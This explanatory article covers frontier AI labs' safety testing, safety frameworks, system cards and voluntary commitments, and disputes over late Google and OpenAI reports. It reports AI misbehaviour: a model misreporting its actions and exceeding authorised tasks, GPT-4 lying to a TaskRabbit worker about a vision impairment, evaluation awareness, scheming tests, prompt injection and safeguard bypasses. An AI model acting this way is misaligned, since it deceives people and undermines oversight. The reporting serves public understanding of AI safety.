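# Safety norms among frontier AI labs: testing before release, safety reports and public criticism of rivals

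## What AI developers are expected to do before a release

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they appear. Safety norms among these labs are shared expectations that a lab will test a model for danger before releasing it, publish what the tests found, and respond when outsiders, including researchers at rival labs, say publicly that the lab fell short. These norms began as voluntary promises and habits, but lawmakers in California and the European Union have since turned parts of them into law.

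OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and has been called SpaceXAI since 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds frontier models.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The market was moving fast at the time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 that same day, and on 22 September the two companies had launched cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026).

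OpenAI's new model fell short on two internal tests, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One tested whether the model accurately described the actions it had taken. The other tested whether it stayed within the task the user had authorised, and the model sometimes continued without permission and tried to call outside tools. News reports disagree on how final OpenAI's decision was. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI dropped the release. Either way, OpenAI did not go ahead with its October launch because the model missed a standard the company had set for itself.

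### Norm, policy, contract and law

A norm is an expectation that members of a group share and are blamed for breaking, even if they never formally agreed to it. The penalty depends on how other people respond. For example, a researcher at a rival lab may post a hostile thread, or a job candidate may choose another employer.

A lab can comply with its own safety framework and still breach the norm, by weakening the framework first. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that all twelve provide for their own revision. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index, *Published company policies*,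 has since listed version 3.1.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. For example, a lab may give an outside tester access to an unreleased model if the tester agrees to keep what it learns confidential. The public cannot enforce such an agreement and will usually never see it.

A law binds a lab whether or not the lab agrees, and the state can punish a breach, but law and company policy can overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company decides much of the content and is then legally required to follow it. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies choose whether to sign, and those that do undertake to define measurable tiers of risk. A single commitment can be company policy, a voluntary pledge and a legal requirement at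 the same time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) traces the frameworks both to voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and, increasingly, to legislation.

### From a threat to a published report

Most frameworks set out roughly the same steps. The lab describes a threat, tests whether the model has the capability that threat would require, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards, decides whether to release the model, and publishes its findings. The steps before release make up the pre-deployment assessment. Real schedules are less orderly, since labs also test during training and after release.

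Developers start with a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could contribute to severe harm. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The lab's own safety staff usually write the threat models, often with advice from specialists, and at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group approves them. A lab's safety framework gives it no reason to test for dangers the framework doesn't list. These frameworks are public, so anyone can compare them. Google DeepMind's covers manipulation of people and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

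Most of the labour goes into testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The reliability of such results depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If a model refuses a question about pathogens, the refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. Testers therefore give it tools, try many prompts, or use a version trained not to refuse. Without this effort, a low score may just reflect poor testing, but only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment on elicitation.

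A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed were of this kind, as was Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5.5. The audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Propensities are harder to measure than abilities, partly because of evaluation awareness: a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to 吕, Anthropic conceded in its notes on Claude Sonnet 5.5 that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail.

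Government institutes and other outside organisations can check a lab's tests by running their own. METR, an American non-profit, studies what AI models can do on their own and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. Its American counterpart is the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, and SecureBio works on biological risk. These testers depend on the labs for access, and METR also accepts free use of the companies' models for its research.

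When no outsider has had access to a model, readers have to rely on one party's account of its test results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of these benchmarks don't cover weapons or hacking, so the figures describe AI testing in general. But there is no obvious reason to expect dangerous-capability tests to be easier to check, and labs have good grounds to keep those partly secret.

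Next, the lab compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these arrangements if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches the threshold, the lab takes a measure it named in advance. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, in version 2.2 of its policy, is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons.

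A lab's own staff judge how much help from a model counts as meaningful, and an outsider with every test result could still disagree in good faith. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that companies set these levels ad hoc and with little justification, so nobody can compare or audit them properly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most frameworks measure how much a new model adds to the AI already available, so a series of small additions can reach a level that nobody would have accepted in one jump. This general worry seems right, but it applies less to OpenAI's biology threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind likewise measures biological risk against a world without generative AI.

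If the model crosses the threshold, or the lab cannot rule out that it has, engineers add safeguards to limit misuse or misbehaviour, such as refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, and restricted access. Security staff also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. The lab then assesses the remaining risk, often after red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. It may present the result as a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can help at this stage if the lab gives them access. For a review published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

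Someone senior then has to decide whether to release the model. Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The release decision is the hardest step to check from outside. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument Google DeepMind had published that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. The company cited the argument in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but after comparing the documents, the reviewers could not tell whether it had influenced the release decision or was simply research.

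Labs also decide when to deploy a model internally, often before its release, and the public sees even less of this decision. A model that writes code and runs experiments for the company's own engineers can do damage inside the lab too. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Press reports differ on what was delayed. Johnson describes a delay to the release and limits on staff use, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay to training.

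Before it announced the delay, Anthropic had given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access". This could in principle let them watch the company make a decision, which readers of a published document cannot do.

Finally, labs are expected to publish a system card with the model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, covers tests before and after release as well as evaluations by METR and Apollo. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to the model card, a short note on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly, which researchers first proposed in 2018. Companies use the terms differently. Google still calls its documents model cards, and many of Meta's "system cards" explain how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Anyone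 can read a system card, but readers cannot see what the lab left out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei admitted this about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

### Why a lab might skip a step, and why it might not

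Suppose a model is ready, a rival will launch next week, and the safety team asks for three more weeks. The delay would immediately lose the lab sales and attention, while much of the harm the tests might prevent would fall on other people. Bad results would add to the lab's losses, because it would then have to build safeguards. A frank system card also gives critics material they would not have if the lab published nothing.

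A lab can also skip safety steps less visibly, by running a weaker test or interpreting a vague threshold in its own favor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a company can defend almost any pace of release this way while claiming much the same commitments as its competitors. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax a commitment if rivals do not keep a comparable one.

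Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that concern for reputation pushes against it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has a stake in this claim and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because a few thousand people have the skills that every lab wants.

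Staff can also press their own employer. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. According to Fortune (2026), some in the industry saw the two companies' later pauses in training as a direct result.

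Investors may mind delays less than one would expect. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay, but one morning's trading in a stock listed less than two weeks earlier is weak evidence.

Regulators give labs another reason to comply, beyond the threat of penalties. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and a company that has just held back a model can argue more convincingly that it can be trusted with voluntary rules. It may also come to want binding rules that cover its rivals, because it loses ground to them if it delays alone. Amodei's November essay paired Anthropic's delay with a call for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators across the industry.

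## The first promises to test and publish, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, AI developers weren't expected to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or to publish the result. That expectation formed over about six years, mostly through documents that companies wrote themselves or non-binding agreements they signed. Much of the later argument over who broke which promise is about how these documents were worded.

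### Model cards and GPT-2

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each trained model they release. Most of the team worked at Google, and they were concerned about bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on some groups than on others, and the documentation, if there was any, gave buyers little warning.

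The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. The first two cover basic details of the model (who built it, when, which version, how it was trained) and its intended uses, along with uses the developer rules out. The third, "factors", lists what might change performance, such as a person's age or the camera that took the picture. The rest cover metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported separately for each group and for combinations of traits such as age and race, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups.

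"Model Cards for Model Reporting" did not ask developers to test for dangerous abilities or to hold a model back if the results were poor. It also let companies withhold information. It noted that the training-data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and model cards were not meant to force anyone to reveal proprietary techniques.

OpenAI introduced the idea of holding a model back in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but declined to release the full version. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August and the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it let outside researchers study the larger versions for signs of misuse. OpenAI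 also posted a model card and credited Mitchell and colleagues for the format.

Many researchers disliked the plan. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, since academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. Others thought the warnings were mainly good publicity. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. This was probably the most damaging objection, because it meant the precaution had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

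In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is hard to interpret because the company had never said what evidence would have made it stop. Still, OpenAI had delayed a release on safety grounds, and the main harm to the company was ridicule.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card of about 60 pages. OpenAI borrowed the term, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product around a model, not only in the model.

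The card covered risks including false statements, hateful content, disinformation, privacy, weapons and hacking. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to probe early versions of the model. The card showed answers from an early version beside those from the launch version, so readers could see which requests the launch version refused.

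The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It concluded that the versions it tried could not do so effectively. During one exercise, the model persuaded a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

The technical report that accompanied the card did not give the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Model cards are supposed to include several of these details, and researchers complained loudly. But the limits on outside testing seem more serious for judging danger. The Alignment Research Center had no access to the final version and could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. The only outside test of autonomy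 therefore did not cover the model released to the public, and it may have understated what a determined user could get the model to do.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would make such testing and reporting routine. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first is to red-team models internally and externally, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication and bias. The sixth is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope".

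Each report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect what the model should be used for, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies need to publish results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

The words "within scope" narrow this a lot, because the commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the examples. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each new release. Almost every flagship model since July 2023 needs a report under the first reading, while under the second a company that only matches its rivals' best model doesn't have to publish one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, take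 it to mean the state of the art when the companies signed.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), differs in scope from the earlier one and applies to any model that outperforms the signing company's best model so far. Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen signatories.

The commitments also don't explain how red-teaming results should affect deployment, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find something alarming, report it, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. The commitments don't settle whether outside experts can test the version about to be released, which was the problem with GPT-4.

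In October 2023 the G7 countries added a voluntary code of conduct with a similar promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly. Google and other companies agreed to comply.

### The first safety frameworks

Safety frameworks were meant to fill the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found, by setting in advance which test results would make a lab stop. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, drawing on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2.

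A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people can do with search engines and textbooks. Early signs of an ability to replicate itself also qualify. By catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It deliberately kept other companies' language models out of the baseline, to avoid a race to the bottom in which each lab excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to somebody else's. (Later versions of the policy do tie some commitments to what competitors do.)

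Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better methods. It meant to set the tests to trigger well before the real danger level, with a sixfold margin. If a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the danger proved real, it would keep training paused until that security was in place. It would deploy an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts had attacked the safeguards for at least dozens of hours per topic and failed.

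A summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in late 2023 led more companies to publish safety policies. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines before the summit, as did Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would score high in the last area if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, but it could continue developing one that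 scored high.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company called its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the first one for biology was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means. If a model came close to a threshold, the company would draw up a response plan, which was a looser commitment than Anthropic's promise to pause. The framework was not yet working when it was published, and Google DeepMind aimed to have it working by early 2025.

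The three biology thresholds are worded similarly, and none contains a number. Anthropic did set a number for autonomy, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, which shows that a more precise threshold was possible where tests existed. OpenAI admitted that its levels were "speculative". The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the document as a pleasant surprise, but called it vague in places, considered the "critical" thresholds too high, and argued that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. That criticism applies to all three companies. METR compared the three policies and found that each expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, rather than a promise to establish it.

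### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, sixteen companies agreed to write documents of this kind at a summit the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The signatories included all the leading American labs, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and, this time, xAI. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, welcomed the pledges as agreement on "basic safety standards" and groundwork for regulation.

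The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This tied test results to a decision, which the White House text had not done, but each company would set its own thresholds.

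The Seoul commitments were in some ways weaker on publishing than the White House ones. The companies affirmed that they would publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but the Seoul text left out the White House list of what a report must contain. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the other commitments, except where openness would be dangerous or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides what is disproportionate, but it should still share the details it withholds with its home government or another trusted body, as appropriate.

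The summit did lead AI companies to produce safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had assessed twelve of them by December 2025. The xAI framework that METR linked in its March 2025 comparison was still a draft.

### Governments begin to test

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States also created an AI Safety Institute. Several governments agreed at Bletchley that next-generation models should be tested before and after deployment, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

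Getting access to unreleased models took longer. Nolan and Kahn report that Google gave early generations of Gemini to the British institute. In May 2024 the institute published its first results, on five unnamed models, and found that basic tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June. In August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute that gave it access to their models before and after release.

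The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. They assessed both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards, which the American testers got around in most attempts. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

Neither institute could stop a release, and both declined to judge whether the models were safe to release. This limited what the testing could achieve, but it was the first time anyone other than the lab or a tester it chose had measured a frontier model before the public could use it and then published figures.

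### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the sixteen signatories. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

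The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed a year after most of the others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading labs founded in July 2023, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in a table. In the scoring that gives 17%, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have good security but prefer not to publish details that could help thieves.

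The companies' average score for public reporting was 64%. All sixteen earned points for reporting what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Five companies, not including Google, published the results of adversarial testing.

These scores reflect what companies disclosed more than how they acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score on another commitment may have kept it without saying so publicly. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Anthropic received full marks for watermarking audio and images because it made no models that produce either. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a report came out with the model or months later.

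### Release, frontier and due date

Among other things, the promises did not settle what counts as late, and people argued about it repeatedly in the following years. They also argued about what counts as a release and which models count as frontier models.

The White House text covers "public releases", while the frameworks regulate deployment, a word the labs used differently. For OpenAI it meant releasing a technology "for external impact". Anthropic's deployment measures for ASL-3 also covered use by its own staff. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as a public release. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft disclosed that its Bing chatbot, which it had been opening to users since February, already ran on the model. Those users had been using GPT-4 for weeks before anyone published a system card. Labs also released models as "previews" or "experiments", sometimes only to paying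 subscribers, and none of the early texts specifies whether these count.

The three texts differ on whether a lab must report on a model that equals the best one on the market without beating it. Under the July 2023 wording, the lab need not report if "current" means the day of release. Under the September wording, it must report if the model beats the lab's own previous best. The Seoul definition also covers this model, because it includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The strongest American labs had signed in July, so they may have had the narrowest duty to report, while xAI had signed only the Seoul text. A small model with one dangerous skill might fall outside all three.

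Neither set of commitments gives a due date for the report. The introduction to the July 2023 text describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and counts publishing the results as part of that duty, so a critic can argue that the report should come first. Anthropic's policy, however, allowed it to share evaluation results after deployment "where possible", sometimes with a further delay. The government institutes published their findings on Claude four weeks after its release. OpenAI had set an example of same-day publication with GPT-4, but no company had promised to continue the practice. Google therefore missed no explicit deadline when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that one was "forthcoming".

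## Late and missing safety reports at Google and OpenAI, early 2025

Between February and April 2025, Google and OpenAI released three products without the safety documents people had come to expect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI released Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and GPT-4.1, a model for software developers.

| Release | First access | First safety document | Days between | Company's explanation |
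|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025, for Pro subscribers | System card, 25 February | 23 | Testing came before the launch, and more testing before wider release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April; dangerous-capability results added 28 April | 22 (34 to the added results) | The release was "experimental"; tests were done and a report was coming |
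| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025, for developers | No system card; some safety scores on a web page, 14 May | No card (30 to the scores) | "Not a frontier model" |

### Deep Research

OpenAI first offered Deep Research to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI didn't release under its own name until 16 April. Pro subscribers therefore had access to a form of o3 about ten weeks early, and for the first three of those weeks OpenAI had not published a system card.

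According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company completed "rigorous safety testing", Preparedness Framework evaluations and governance reviews before releasing deep research to Pro users. It then did more human and automated testing before offering the tool to more people. Staging a release this way is reasonable, and OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't publish the first round of results until the second round was over.

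Users had reason to want those results, because OpenAI rated the model "medium" for all four dangers it tracked, the highest rating its framework allowed for a deployed model. The card also covers problems specific to a model that reads the web. For example, a malicious page can contain instructions that the model then follows. OpenAI's defences cut the success rate of the text-based attacks it tried from roughly 1.5–4% to about 0.5% or less. One outside tester used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

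### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before releasing it, citing "internal development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", the latter run by staff outside the model's development team. The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave another reason for the missing card. She said that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card when the model went into production.

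The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April. It described the model's design and training data in general terms and compared its benchmark scores with those of rival models. The safety results came from automated tests and were all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of breaking Google's content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower on text and 4.2 points lower on images. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy".

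Google wrote in the card that the model sometimes lectured people. It also wrote that it had run evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, but it included no results from them, so readers could not learn whether the model could help someone make a weapon. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the documentation "meager". Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

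On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages, adding the missing results on weapons, hacking, AI research and deceptive alignment, meaning a model's ability to undermine human control without being noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels. Specialists judged its answers on weapons more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, but found that they didn't consistently get a user past the hardest steps. In the deceptive alignment tests, the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven that tested its awareness of its own situation.

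The hacking results were the most worrying. The model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges in one set, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It also reached an "alert threshold", a warning line Google sets well below the critical level, for help with serious cyberattacks. Google thought a model in the next few months might reach the critical level itself, so it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. Google told users this almost five weeks after they could first use the model.

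The card also leaves doubt about when Google ran these tests. In the version dated 9 May, Google says that evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it "confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. The alert thresholds are meant to work this way, so that if one model stays below them, Google can assume that models built before the next round of testing will stay below the critical levels. The April card listed the framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release". The May version drops those words and describes the framework testing separately. This may be only an edit, but neither version dates the tests, and the spokesperson's statement of 2 April didn't mention them. Google clearly did some safety testing before the launch, but it is less clear whether it had finished testing this particular model for dangerous capabilities.

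The May version also shows how much the safety scores depended on the test. After Google revised its automated evaluations, the March model's measured improvement on text rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points, while its improvement on images fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures directly.

### Does a preview count as a release?

Google had rolled Gemini 2.5 Pro out to all its free users within days of the launch, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Doshi's defence would be fair if only a few hundred invited testers could use the model. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones make an exception for experimental models, and calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous if people can use it to plan an attack.

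Google also changed the model's label without changing the model. The April card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview", but the benchmark scores in it came from the "experimental" version of 25 March. In May, Google renamed the model in the card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from a newer preview.

Google's timing is easier to defend than its handling of questions about outside testing, because the promises set no deadline. The Seoul commitments ask companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The April card didn't mention outside testers, and the update mentioned some without naming them.

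PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, made both complaints in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It argued that the late report violated the spirit of Google's promise to assess risks before deployment, and that Google explicitly violated its promise to explain governments' role by saying nothing about it. This distinction seems about right, although the promise to explain has no deadline either.

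On 29 August 2025 the group published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline for every release, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates.

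Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Google then told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March. Its other outside testers included Apollo Research and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis. So the statement was accurate, but readers could have wrongly taken it to mean that the British government had checked the model before release. An institute that gets a model after release can still find problems, but it can't help the company decide whether to release it. Google had taken almost five months to answer a question it could have answered in one sentence, and the answer was worse for the company than the letter's charges.

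### GPT-4.1 and who decides what is frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. The programmer Simon Willison noted that some developers had already been using it for two weeks under the codename Quasar. OpenAI said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks.

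For its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy. A spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework and its 2023 promise. The framework covers any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address, while the promise covers only models beyond the "current industry frontier".

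If "current" means the day of release, OpenAI was right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* calls the model "a leading model for coding" and reports that it completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini completed 49.3%. But Google's April card lists 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same test. On a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, far below o3-mini's 87.3%. If "current" means July 2023, when OpenAI signed, the promise covers GPT-4.1, since it beat even GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, "across the board".

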